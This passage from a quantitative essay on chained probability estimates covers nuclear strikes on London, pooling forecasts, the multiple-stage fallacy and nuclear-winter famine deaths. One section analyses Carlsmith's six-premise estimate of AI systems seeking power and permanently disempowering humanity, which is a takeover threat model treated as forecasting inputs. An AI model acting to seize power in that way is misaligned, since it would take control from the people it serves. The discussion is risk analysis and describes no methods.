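| Risk per million people | 24 | 370 |

Scoblic's result is about 15 times as high, but the new starting point contributes little to the difference. Scoblic's figure is 1.6 times as high in the first row, 3.6 times as high for the chance that London is hit, and 2.8 times as high for the chance of being trapped there.

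Scoblic considered the 18% the weakest number in the chain. It implies an 82% chance that a nuclear war in Europe would not reach London, and strategists have argued since the start of the Cold War about whether anyone could control such a war. Russian doctrine also lists political centres as targets. He thought 50% was reasonable for an open question, but his own estimate was higher.

Two of the forecasters replied that the probability of an open question needn't be near 50%. They listed four outcomes: a one-off accident, containment in Ukraine, containment in Europe, and escalation to places like London. Someone who knew nothing else would give each 25%, and would lower the last because both sides want to avoid losing London and Moscow. Scoblic answered that the result depends on the list. Anyone can make escalation look as unlikely as they like by splitting containment into one battlefield,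 one region and several neighbouring countries. He was right, but his own 50% also depends on a list, in his case of two outcomes.

The disagreement about evacuation was partly a misunderstanding. Scoblic had imagined people trying to leave after a nuclear war had begun in Europe, when the roads would be full. The forecasters meant readers who would leave at earlier warning signs. Scoblic accepted that these readers would have a better chance of escape, although he doubted that many would stay away from home for months. If we replace his 70% chance of failing to escape with 25%, his estimate falls from 370 to 132 in a million. The forecasters said that this put him within the range of their own estimates, but it is close to, and still above, their highest estimate of 112.5.

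He had also first assumed that the 78% referred to a single small weapon, for which he would have given 8%. Two people can multiply probabilities for the same four steps and get results that differ by about a factor of ten because they have different weapons in mind.

A conditional probability can be misleading when someone quotes it without its condition. In October, Samotsvety cited Scoblic's 5% as the chance of a nuclear exchange within a month, multiplied it by his 65% chance that an exchange would include a strike on London, and reported a 3.2% chance of such a strike. But the 5% was for a conventional war within a year. Scoblic's actual figure for London was 0.10% × 65%, or about 0.07% a month, so Samotsvety's figure was almost 50 times too high.

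### One question asked in two ways

The October 2022 chain started from the 5.3% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month. The team then gave a 2.5% chance that nuclear conflict would spread beyond Ukraine in the month after that, and a 14% chance that London would be hit in the month after the first bomb outside Ukraine.

0.053 × 0.0254 × 0.1424 = 0.00019, or 0.019%

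Samotsvety checked this against the same forecasters' direct answers for London in October, which had pooled to 0.066%, more than three times the product.

The product, 0.019%, should have been larger than the direct forecast, because its three staggered windows cover up to three months, while the direct question ended on 31 October. Suppose Russia had used a weapon in Ukraine on 30 October, the conflict had spread on 20 November and a missile had hit London on 10 December. Each event falls within a month of the one before, so this sequence counts towards the product but not towards the direct forecast.

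Part of the reason for the mismatch is that the chain leaves out every strike on London that doesn't start in Ukraine, such as a launch after a false alarm. The forecasters gave a 0.006% chance of a strike on London in October if Russia used no nuclear weapon in Ukraine. By the law of total probability,

0.019% + 0.947 × 0.006% = 0.025%.

The direct answer is still 2.6 times as high, so the missing path closes only about an eighth of the gap.

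Nuño Sempere, who wrote the update, said that a threefold difference is fairly normal when people estimate events with a probability below 1%. He would give more weight to the product. His explanation is plausible, since few people have a feel for the difference between 0.02% and 0.06%, but it would account for a gap in either direction. The forecasters' individual answers allow a better explanation, based on whether the answers are pooled before or after multiplying.

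### Windows that overlap

A simple example illustrates the effect of staggered windows. Suppose event A has a 10% chance of happening this year, and B has a 20% chance of happening within a year after A. In both cases the chance is the same for every day of the window. Multiplying gives a 2% probability that A happens this year and B follows within a year. The probability that both happen by 31 December is only 1%.

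If A happens in January, B has almost the whole of its window left before the year ends. If A happens in December, B has hardly any. Let t be the date of A as a fraction of the year. The part of B's window that falls before the end of the year is 1 − t, so B has a probability of 0.20 × (1 − t) of happening in time. Adding up over all dates for A gives

∫₀¹ 0.10 × 0.20 × (1 − t) dt = 0.02 × ½ = 1%.

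The other 1% consists of futures in which B comes next year.

For risks that vary over time, let f(t) be the probability density of A's date and G(s) the probability that B happens within a time s after A. The probability of both by a deadline T is then

∫₀ᵀ f(t) G(T − t) dt.

If three steps must happen in sequence, and each is spread evenly over a window as long as the whole horizon, a sixth of the product of their probabilities falls before the deadline. With n steps, the fraction is 1/n!, or 1/(1 × 2 × … × n). Samotsvety's October figures for a year, 16%, 9.6% and 23%, multiply to 0.36%. The windows run one after another and cover up to three years, so someone who reads 0.36% as the risk to London over the next twelve months could be overstating it by a factor of six.

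The correction factor of six assumes that the risks are spread evenly over time. One of the October forecasters expected any escalation beyond Ukraine to be almost immediate, and another thought a war between NATO and Russia would reach London very quickly. In the example above, if B can happen only in the month after A, about 96% of the product falls within the year, so the probability that both happen in that year is 1.9%. The correction matters when the gap between steps is long compared with the horizon.

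The analyst can avoid the problem by giving every step the same closing date, as in "if A happens this year, will B also happen by 31 December?" The product then has a single horizon. The forecaster has to allow for A happening late in the year, and a reminder of this in the question is useful. If a platform has already published forecasts with staggered windows, the analyst can either apply the integral or state the longer horizon beside the result.

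### Pool first or multiply first

When several people have estimated the probability of every step, the analyst can either pool the estimates for each step and multiply the results, or multiply each person's estimates together and pool the products. The two methods can give very different answers.

Suppose one forecaster gives A a 50% chance and B, given A, a 1% chance, while another gives 1% and 50%. They agree that A and B together have a 0.5% chance. But the arithmetic mean for each step is 25.5%, and multiplying the two means gives 6.5%, which is 13 times what either forecaster believes. The means make both steps fairly likely, although each forecaster thinks one of them is very unlikely.

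The error can also go the other way. If one forecaster gives 50% to both steps and the other gives 1% to both, the step averages are again 25.5% and their product is again 6.5%. The forecasters' own products are 25% and 0.01%, with a mean of 12.5%. The published averages alone therefore can't tell us whether the group's mean is 0.5% or 12.5%. In general,

mean of the products = product of the means + covariance,

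where the covariance is positive if people who give a high answer to one step tend to give a high answer to the other.

The geometric mean of the probabilities gives the same result whether the forecasts are pooled before or after multiplying. For each step it is √(0.50 × 0.01), or 7.1%, and 7.1% × 7.1% is 0.5%. However, the pooled chance that A happens (7.1%) and the pooled chance that it doesn't (70.4%) don't add up to 100%. The geometric mean of odds avoids this problem, but it gives 9.1% per step and 0.83% for both, which is close to the correct 0.5% but not equal to it.

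Multiplying each person's probabilities together before pooling works with any pooling rule. An analyst who uses the arithmetic mean and also wants a pooled figure for each step can weight each person's conditional probability of B by the probability they gave A. In the first example, the person who gave A 50% gets 98% of the weight on the next step. The pooled conditional probability becomes 2.0%, and 25.5% × 2.0% = 0.5%. This weighting makes sense because B matters only if A happens, and in that case the person who gave A the higher probability will have been the better forecaster.

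Samotsvety published all seven forecasters' answers in October, apparently in the same order under each question, so we can multiply each forecaster's chain of probabilities before pooling the results. The table also adds each forecaster's probability of a strike without nuclear use in Ukraine.

| Forecaster | Path through Ukraine | Both paths | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62% | 1.69% | 1% |
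| 2 | 0.054% | 0.056% | 0.056% |
| 3 | 0.0026% | 0.125% | 0.125% |
| 4 | 0.00000005% | 0.000001% | 0.000001% |
| 5 | 0.0018% | 0.0027% | 0.0144% |
| 6 | 0.0048% | 0.014% | 0.12% |
| 7 | 0.175% | 0.180% | 0.1% |

Forecasters 2, 3 and 4 gave direct answers that matched their totals almost exactly, and they had probably done the calculation themselves. Forecasters 1 and 7 gave direct answers a little over half their totals, as we would expect from the staggered windows. The whole gap comes from forecasters 5 and 6, whose direct answers were five and nine times what their own steps implied.

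Pooling these products by Samotsvety's rule, which leaves out the highest and lowest, gives 0.012% for the path through Ukraine and 0.034% for both paths. Multiplying the pooled steps had given 0.019% and 0.025%. The results differ partly because the team trimmed each step separately and so left out different people at different steps. The direct estimate of 0.066% is less than twice the 0.034%. The obvious follow-up would have been to show forecasters 5 and 6 their two answers and ask which they believed.

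The chain's original three steps also left out about 98% of forecaster 3's risk, which came from the path without nuclear use in Ukraine.

### Whether long chains come out too low

Critics of this method say that an analyst can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes his three reasons why this happens: people multiply unconditional probabilities, they forget other routes to the same event, and they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%.

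Yudkowsky's main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who had described six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. Grindley recalls in *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right* that Silver put Trump's chance at 2% in August 2015. An average chance of 52% per stage gives that figure. Trump won the nomination, and Silver wrote that he had made a big mistake and not just been unlucky. One case doesn't prove much, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, but it is easy to see how the error could arise.

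Suppose a war can reach a capital city only through three escalations, all decided by the same leader. There is a 20% chance that the leader is reckless and an 80% chance that the leader is cautious. A reckless leader would have a 90% chance of escalating at each stage, and a cautious one 10%. Before the war, the chance that this leader would escalate at any given stage is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. Someone who multiplies the three stages together using 26% for each would estimate a 1.8% chance that the war reaches the capital.

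The correct answer is 0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.1³, or 14.7%. After one escalation the leader is more likely to be reckless, so the chance of another is 65%, and after two it is 86%. Multiplying the unconditional probabilities gave only about one eighth of the correct answer, although each probability was correct on its own.

People who know this rule can still fail to follow it. Yudkowsky thought that imagining an unexpected event changes our minds much less than seeing it happen. One of Samotsvety's October forecasters had the same worry about the team's estimate. The forecaster felt able to model the situation as it stood, but not a world in which somebody had just broken the nuclear taboo.

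Reluctance to give extreme probabilities can cause a large error when many steps are multiplied together. If each of ten steps has a 99% chance given the steps before it, the whole chain has about a 90% chance. A forecaster who never goes above 90% for any step will estimate at most about 35% for the chain, and one who stops at 80% will estimate at most about 11%.

Kaufman had a stake in the question, because Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's own chain an egregious case. Kaufman had used it to estimate the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. He replied that his probabilities were conditional, that he knew of no other likely route to revival, and that he had wanted the answer to be high. He admitted that his first version had so many "other" categories that they alone came to a 75% chance of failure.

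His best evidence for the method comes from business. To estimate what share of a website's visitors will become paying customers, companies multiply the shares who get through each stage, and he reports that this works much better than guessing the overall share. But those companies can observe thousands of visitors at every stage, and nobody has such data for a nuclear war, so the comparison is better evidence for multiplying good conditional probabilities than for guessing them.

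### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Its argument has six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones. Professional superforecasters later estimated the probabilities of the same premises, and Carlsmith reports their results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

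| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
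| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% |

Unlike the totals alone, the table shows that the two sides disagree almost entirely about what happens after the trillion dollars of damage. Up to that point, Carlsmith's product is 13.5% and the superforecasters' is 10.4%, but the last two premises multiply to 38% for Carlsmith and 2% for the superforecasters. Carlsmith regards the final premise as largely a matter of philosophy. An analyst estimating only the probability of the loss of power can leave it out, which gives 5.4% and 0.5%.

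The superforecasters' column also raises the problem of pooling order. Its six medians multiply to 0.2%, but the group's median for the whole argument was 1%. Someone who saw only the six medians would have reported only one-fifth of the risk that the group itself gave.

Carlsmith discussed several weaknesses of the method. People may treat the steps as less connected than they are because it is hard to imagine the earlier premises being true. The result may also depend on the number of premises, but he warned that a very short argument can hide how many things have to happen. A catastrophe could also happen when one of the premises is false, for example if somebody built dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. The product is therefore a lower bound even for this kind of catastrophe, and Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for the missing paths.

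To test whether the number of steps mattered, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. They multiply to 4.6%, close to the original 5%. He also restated the premises as things going well instead of badly. These are weak tests, because he wrote all the versions and kept his numbers consistent between them. A better test would give the short version to one group and the long version to another.

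The result was much more sensitive to the inputs. With low and high values for each premise, it ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Carlsmith's own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood, and by May 2022 he had raised it to over 10%.

The first premise looks much more likely now than it did in 2021. In Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), an AI working with one researcher found a serious attack on a proposed American standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. Companies also sell AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks, which largely confirms the second premise. If we set both premises to 100% and keep the other four numbers the same, Carlsmith's estimate rises from 5% to 9.9%. But keeping them the same is hard to justify, because he chose them for a world in which such AI might not arrive until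 the 2060s, and an early arrival leaves less time to make it safe.

### Ten steps to transformative AI

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used an even longer chain to estimate the probability that, by 2043, AI could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. This could be the first event in an estimate of a catastrophe, though it isn't one itself.

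| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for such AI | 60% | 85% |
| A way for it to learn faster than humans | 40% | not needed |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% | 90% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 99% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
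| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | 98% |
| Product | 0.4% | 41% |

They conceded that any framework with ten factors is almost bound to give a low answer, but offered the 41% estimate for 2100 as evidence that theirs was fair. That estimate shows that ten factors can produce a high number, but only if they average about 90%. The factors for 2043 average 58%.

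The low result depends mainly on two technical judgements, the probabilities assigned to the learning and cost steps, and less on the number of steps. Setting those two probabilities to 100% raises the estimate from 0.4% to 6.2%, while removing all five derailments, which are half of the steps, raises it only to 1.1%. A critic should therefore start with the learning and cost steps.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also considered whether they had overlooked parallel paths or used unconditional numbers, and thought they had done neither. They had adjusted several steps for a world close to such AI. They raised some probabilities because that world would build chip factories faster, and lowered others because governments would be more likely to regulate and rival powers more likely to go to war. Using unconditional numbers can therefore make a product too high or too low.

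The paper's weakest assumption was that early AI would do little to speed up the remaining steps. If AI helps to design algorithms, chips and robots, success at one step makes the others more likely, so the probabilities should rise together. In 2023 the paper pointed out that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had little ability to plan. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours.

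Robots have made less progress. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts to control a simulated humanoid.

The paper also cited how investors valued Anthropic. If transformative AI was worth $100 trillion a year and Anthropic had a 10% chance of capturing a tenth of that for ten years, the company should have been worth $10 trillion. It was worth about $4 billion, which the paper took as decent evidence that informed people didn't expect such AI by 2043. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026), the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. By the paper's reasoning, this mostly removes that evidence.

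None of this amounts to AI that can do nearly all work cheaply, and 2043 is still 16 years away. But raising the algorithm, learning and cost steps alone to 90% each would increase the estimate from 0.4% to 7.6%. The "under 1%" figure depended on 2023 judgments about a few steps, so it shouldn't go into a current estimate.

### Choosing the number of steps

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how listing many separate routes to a catastrophe can make the estimate too high, whereas listing many steps can make it too low. Suppose an analyst thinks of ten independent ways a disaster could start and gives each 5%, because going lower seems rash. The chance of at least one is then about 40%. If the right figure for each was 0.5%, the total should have been about 4.9%.

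An analyst who adds a path because the main chain's product seems too low should estimate that path as carefully as the chain itself. In the October estimate, one question about strikes on London without nuclear use in Ukraine covered everything the chain had missed. A catch-all path like this can't overlap with the main one, and it gives people no incentive to invent scenarios.

A step is worth including if there is evidence about it that doesn't apply to the catastrophe as a whole, or if people disagree about it. Scoblic's step for conventional war meets the first condition because there is a record of such wars starting or not starting. Separate steps for pandemics and depressions, at 90% and 95%, add little except two more chances to estimate slightly too low, so one step for both would be enough.

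The best safeguard is to also ask forecasters for a direct estimate of the total probability. The survey for Carlsmith's superforecasters asked whether the product of their answers differed much from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. A forecaster who sees a product of 0.2% beside a direct answer of 2% has to change one of them or explain the gap. Neither number is automatically better, since a direct answer can be a vague impression and a product can accumulate small errors.

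AI forecasters make it easy to test how the number of steps affects an estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* estimates that the best systems are about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, although the Institute last collected human forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. An analyst can give the same system one catastrophe as a single question, as three steps and as ten, in separate sessions. If the overall probability falls steadily as the number of steps increases, the way the question is divided is affecting the estimate. The test can't show which version is right, and these systems have been weaker on conditional questions than on plain ones, so their answers are better used to check the structure of a chain than to supply its probabilities.

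## Worked estimate: famine deaths from nuclear war before 2050

In 2023 the analyst Vasco Grilo estimated that there would be 12.9 million expected deaths before 2050, or 496,000 a year, from famine caused by a nuclear war cooling the climate. Grilo published every input, so anyone can examine the estimate and change it.

Nuclear weapons set cities on fire. If the fires are intense enough, they carry soot into the stratosphere, which begins roughly 12 km up. No rain washes the soot out there, so it can stay for years and block sunlight. This cools the surface and ruins harvests, even in countries that took no part in the war. The severe form of this cooling is called nuclear winter. Grilo counted only deaths from hunger due to the cooling, not deaths from the explosions, from the cold itself, or from famines that follow the loss of ports, factories and power grids.

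The estimate's three top-level numbers are a 32% chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war before 2050, a 10.3% chance that such a war grows to at least 1,070 detonations, and an average of 392 million famine deaths if it does.

0.32 × 0.103 × 392,000,000 = 12.9 million

The first two come from forecasts on Metaculus. The third comes from a severity model with inputs of its own.

| Input for a large war | Value |
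|---|---|
| Detonations | 2,090 |
| Share of detonations on cities | 21.5% |
| Soot reaching the stratosphere per city detonation | 49,100 tonnes |
| Total soot (product of the above) | 22.1 million tonnes |
| Share of people who starve at that level of soot | 4.43% |
| World population | 8.86 billion |
| Famine deaths | 392 million |

### The chance of a large war

The 32% was the Metaculus forecast on 31 August 2023, and Grilo checked it against the historical rate. A country used nuclear weapons in one of the 79 years from 1945 to 2023, a rate of 1/79, or 1.27% a year. At that rate, the probability of nuclear weapons being used in the 26 years from 2024 to 2049 is 1 − 0.9873^26 = 28.3%, close to the forecast.

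One event is weak evidence, and it happened when no other country could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. The 1.27% annual rate is also uncertain, so compounding it as if it were known exactly overstates the long-run risk. If we describe the uncertainty with a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 78 (mean 1/79), the chance of getting through 26 more years without another event is 78/(78 + 26), or 75%, so the risk is 25%.

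On the other hand, the question's wording may have lowered the forecasts, because accidental and inadvertent detonations don't count. ALLFED, a group that researches how to feed people after global disasters, cites published work that puts the risk of nuclear conflict at up to 1% a year, mainly through inadvertent exchanges. Forecasters who read the rules strictly would have left some of that risk out.

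Metaculus users gave a 39% chance of escalation to at least 100 detonations and an 11% chance of escalation to at least 1,000, given at least one detonation. Grilo then fitted a curve through these two points to estimate the average size of a large war, which the points alone can't provide.

The curve describes the share of the world's warheads that a war would use, so using it requires a forecast of the arsenal's size. Metaculus users expected about 9,500 warheads in 2032 and 9,220 in 2052. If a war comes before 2050 and the risk is constant, its average date is around 2037. A straight line between the two forecasts gives 9,500 − 280 × 5/20 = 9,430 warheads for that year. A hundred detonations would then use 1.06% of the arsenal, and a thousand would use 10.6%.

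A beta distribution with parameters 0.189 and 5.03 passes through both points. Under this distribution, the chance of at least 1,070 detonations is 10.3%, and wars that reach that threshold average 2,090 detonations. Because the curve has two parameters and there are only two points, the exact fit is no evidence that the shape is right.

Another Metaculus question asked directly for the number of detonations, given at least one, and its answers had a very different shape.

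| | Fitted curve | Direct question |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 35 | 9 |
| 95th percentile | 1,810 | 8,420 |

The answers to the direct question imply a smaller typical war than the fitted curve does, but far larger worst wars. A 5% chance of at least 8,420 detonations adds at least 421 detonations to the average, more than the fitted curve's entire average of 342. If a war of that size starved two billion people, this tail alone would contribute 0.32 × 0.05 × 2 billion = 32 million expected deaths, two and a half times Grilo's total.

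Grilo relied on the two threshold questions because people who have to draw a whole distribution probably take less care over its far end. That is a fair reason, and independent evidence also supports a thinner tail. A war with 8,420 detonations would use 89% of the arsenal. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress ordered, criticises earlier studies for assuming that countries would use their entire arsenals, and considers using about 50% more likely. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, almost the same as Grilo's average large war.

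ALLFED, by contrast, expects a war among the great powers to use most of the deployed weapons, because commanders who don't launch their vulnerable land-based missiles and bombers risk losing them. One expert told the research group CEARCH that a war with over 100 detonations involving the United States or Russia would have an 80–90% chance of exceeding 1,000 detonations. The Metaculus figures imply a chance of 11/39, or 28%, though they also cover wars such as one between India and Pakistan. Replacing 28% with 85% would triple Grilo's estimate.

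Specialists and forecasters may well disagree about this step. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops that brought the two groups together to forecast escalation in hypothetical scenarios, partly to measure how much they disagreed.

### From detonations to deaths

The 21.5% share for cities is also a Metaculus forecast. A detonation counts as an attack on a city only if the press doesn't consider a military or industrial site its main target, with an exception for capitals. A bomb aimed at a factory in the middle of a large city therefore counts as an attack on industry, although it would burn the same buildings as an attack on the city. Grilo assumed that detonations outside the 21.5% produce no significant soot, so the total is probably too low. David Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED, suggested a correction of about 20% for military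 targets alone, and Grilo thought 10% more likely.

Grilo used the average yield of an American warhead, 189 kilotons. Each kiloton detonated on a city is assumed to send 260 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, which gives the 49,100 tonnes per detonation. The 260 tonnes is the most disputed number in the estimate.

The estimate links soot to hunger using a 2022 study by Xia and colleagues, who simulated harvests after wars that produced different amounts of soot and calculated how many people the remaining food could support at 1,911 kilocalories per person per day. Grilo took their most favourable case, in which people eat the grain that now goes to livestock and households waste no food, and adjusted it so that international food trade continues. In the adjusted case, the food supports 99.3% of people after 16 million tonnes of soot and 90.2% after 27 million.

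Grilo's 22.1 million tonnes of soot lies between the study's two cases. Soot clears faster in Grilo's model than in the study, so the comparison uses the average amount in the air until the end of the second year. That average is 18.7 million tonnes for Grilo's war and 14.6 and 24.6 million for the study's two cases, which puts Grilo's war 41% of the way from the lower case to the higher. The share of people with food is 99.3% in the lower case and 9.1 percentage points less in the higher one. For Grilo's war, it is therefore 99.3% − 0.41 × 9.1%, or about 95.6%, and the other 4.43% of people starve.

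The favourable case is meant to offset the study's overly pessimistic assumptions. The study assumes that stored food is not rationed and that farmers do not switch to hardier crops, and it treats 1,911 kilocalories a day as the minimum for survival. Yet the food supply in the Central African Republic averaged 1,729 kilocalories a day in 2015, and by Grilo's calculation nutritional deficiencies killed about 0.06% of the population that year. The study also assumes, optimistically, that farmers can still buy fuel, fertiliser and machinery. Grilo supposed that the errors roughly cancel but had little confidence in this.

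The threshold of 1,070 detonations comes from the same curve. In this model, the remaining food is enough for everyone if the war produces less than about 11.3 million tonnes of soot. Producing that much takes 230 city detonations, or 1,070 detonations in all if cities receive 21.5% of the weapons. Grilo set famine deaths from smaller wars to zero.

### Means, medians and a curve with a threshold

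The fitted distribution has a median of 35 detonations and a mean of 342, because a few of the possible wars would be enormous. If deaths were proportional to detonations, using the median instead of the mean would give about a tenth of the expected deaths.

In this model, even the mean gives the wrong answer if the analyst applies it too early. A war with 342 detonations would put about 3.6 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, well below the threshold, so its famine deaths would be zero. The expected deaths are still far above zero, because one war in ten is much larger than the average. When the loss isn't proportional to an input X, the loss at the average of X differs from the average loss:

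E(loss(X)) ≠ loss(E(X)).

Grilo dealt with this by averaging only within the large wars, which removes most of the error from the number of detonations. The error from the other inputs remains, because the model still calculates deaths from a single average amount of soot. If a large war were equally likely to produce 5 million or 39.2 million tonnes, the average would still be 22.1 million. At 5 million nobody starves, and at 39.2 million, if we extend Grilo's line, 17.6% of people do. The average death rate is then 8.8%, twice the figure in the estimate.

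The share of people without food rises from 0.7% to 9.8% between 16 and 27 million tonnes of soot, so 69% more soot means 14 times as many deaths. This counts against Grilo's argument that large wars fall on the roughly straight part of the curve, where averaging does no harm. The uncertainty about soot is also far too wide to fit on that part. CamxRisk's *Nuclear Winter* (2024) makes a similar point about climate models. If damage rises faster than cooling, uncertainty about the cooling makes the expected damage worse than the central estimate.

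At very high levels of soot, the effect reverses, because the number of people who can starve is limited by the population. In Xia and colleagues' results without adaptation, 47 million tonnes of soot leave 2.5 billion people without food and 150 million tonnes leave 5.3 billion, so about three times the soot leaves only about twice as many people hungry. In this range, calculating from the average amount of soot overstates the loss.

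The 21.5% share for cities is also a median, although Grilo generally tried to use means. CEARCH's distribution for that share ranges from 0.7% to 80% and has a mean of 30%. Using the mean would increase the soot by 40%, to 30.8 million tonnes, and the deaths by about 150%, to nearly a billion.

### Inputs that rise together

Multiplying averages is valid if the inputs are independent, but the result is too low if they tend to be high in the same futures, as with conditional probabilities. The number of detonations and the share on cities are unlikely to be independent, because a very large war has probably moved on from missile silos to cities.

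Suppose half of all large wars have 1,200 detonations, with 10% on cities, and the other half have 2,980, with 33% on cities. The averages are 2,090 detonations and 21.5%, as in Grilo's estimate, and multiplying them gives 449 city detonations. The true average is (120 + 983)/2, or 552, which is 23% higher. The gap is larger for deaths because the curve is steep.

Soot and society's response to it may also be connected. Grilo assumed that food trade would continue, arguing that its collapse would mostly result from destroyed infrastructure, which the estimate leaves out. Denkenberger replied that the cooling itself would do much of the damage, since it would cut harvests in the many countries that no bomb had hit. Grilo then calculated that the death rate would be 2.1 times as high if all food trade stopped because of the cooling, and 1.3 times as high if half of it stopped and the cooling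 caused half of that loss. Denkenberger thought the expected death rate could be as high as 25% if the world did not prepare, because other trade and public order could also fail. At that rate, a large war would starve 2.2 billion people, and the expected deaths before 2050 would be 73 million.

There is a convenient formula if two uncertain inputs each follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve:

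E(XY) = E(X) × E(Y) × exp(ρσ₁σ₂).

ρ is the correlation between the logarithms, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. Grilo's 95th percentile for soot per kiloton is 68 times the 5th, so σ₁ is about 1.28. For the death rate at a given amount of soot, Grilo guessed a ratio of 100, so σ₂ is about 1.40. With a correlation of 0.5, the average product is about 2.5 times the product of the averages, since exp(0.5 × 1.28 × 1.40) ≈ 2.5. Nobody has measured this correlation, but it is positive if worse cooling makes countries less willing to share food.

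Correlation also widens the range. Grilo combined four ratios between 95th and 5th percentiles: 3.7 for detonations, 4.4 for the size of the weapons, 68 for soot and 100 for the response. If the inputs are independent, extremes partly offset each other, and the combined ratio is

exp(√(ln²3.7 + ln²4.4 + ln²68 + ln²100)) = about 700.

If all four always moved together, the ratio would be their product, about 110,000. Grilo instead assumed they were independent and estimated a 90% range of 0 to 803 million famine deaths before 2050. The lower end is zero because the model has a 96.7% chance of no large war.

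### The dispute about soot

Two research groups have reached very different conclusions about how much soot a nuclear war would put into the stratosphere. One, often called the Rutgers team, includes Alan Robock of Rutgers University and Brian Toon of the University of Colorado. Jon Reisner leads the other, at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Both groups studied a war between India and Pakistan with 100 bombs of 15 kilotons each, about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

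The Rutgers team estimated that 5 million tonnes of soot would reach the stratosphere. In the Los Alamos simulation, about 0.2 million tonnes rose above 12 km in the first 40 minutes. The Los Alamos team meant this as an upper bound, because their simulation turned all the burned carbon into soot, which they said was 10 to 100 times too much. After adjusting both results for the amount of fuel in today's cities, Grilo got 2,150 tonnes of soot per kiloton from the Rutgers work and 31.5 tonnes from the Los Alamos work, a ratio of 68.

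Much of the argument concerns firestorms, fires so large that they draw in air from all sides and drive a column of smoke upwards. The bombing of Hiroshima caused one, but the bombing of Nagasaki didn't. The first Los Alamos simulation produced no firestorm, and the Rutgers team objected that the simulation had too little fuel. Los Alamos then ran two simulations with much more fuel. In the larger one, winds reached almost 180 metres per second, but the share of soot that rose above 12 km in the first 40 minutes hardly changed, at 5–6%.

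The Rutgers team also criticised the 40-minute limit, since the firestorms of the Second World War burned for hours. The Los Alamos team replied that light materials burn within half an hour and that their burning lifts most of the soot. This isn't fully convincing, because total soot emissions in their first simulation were 32% higher after 40 minutes than after 20.

The most damaging criticism of the Los Alamos result is that its simulations used dry air. When water vapour condenses in a rising plume, it releases heat, which pushes the smoke higher. *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere* (2022) found that moist plumes reach the stratosphere, while dry ones fall well short. Michael Hinge, who has worked on the subject for ALLFED, thinks this seriously weakens the low estimate. However, the study didn't simulate how much soot would be washed out by rain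 from the same moisture.

The high estimate also has weak points. The Rutgers team assumes that rain removes 20% of the soot as it rises. Grilo traced this figure to measurements of forest-fire smoke and found that they are compatible with anything from 0% to 65%, with 44% near the middle. The team's scenarios also aim the weapons at the most densely populated areas first. The pseudonymous Bean (2022) made a more radical criticism in *Nuclear Winter*, arguing that a paper by Toon and colleagues overstated the soot from a war with 4,400 detonations by a factor of about 191. Correcting for this would reduce the soot from 180 million tonnes to less than one million. Bean reached the factor of 191 by multiplying six corrections, each between 1.5 and 8.5. Multiplying six corrections that all lower the estimate can exaggerate as easily as multiplying six pessimistic assumptions, so Bean's result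 is better treated as a warning about the high estimate than as a third estimate.

The National Academies' review left the dispute unsettled. Its committee did no modelling of its own and found large uncertainties at every stage, from what burns in a modern city to how much soot rain removes, which it called a major unknown. The National Academies recommended projects in which different groups run their models on the same cases. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee also wanted researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* describes the review's main aims as finding gaps in the research and giving future work a common basis.

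### Averaging the two soot models

Grilo gave both groups equal weight and took the geometric mean of their results, √(2,150 × 31.5) = 260 tonnes per kiloton. No other choice in the estimate has a larger effect. The alternatives below scale deaths in proportion to soot, as Grilo did.

| Treatment of the two results | Multiplier | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos only | 0.121 | 1.6 million |
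| Geometric mean | 1 | 12.9 million |
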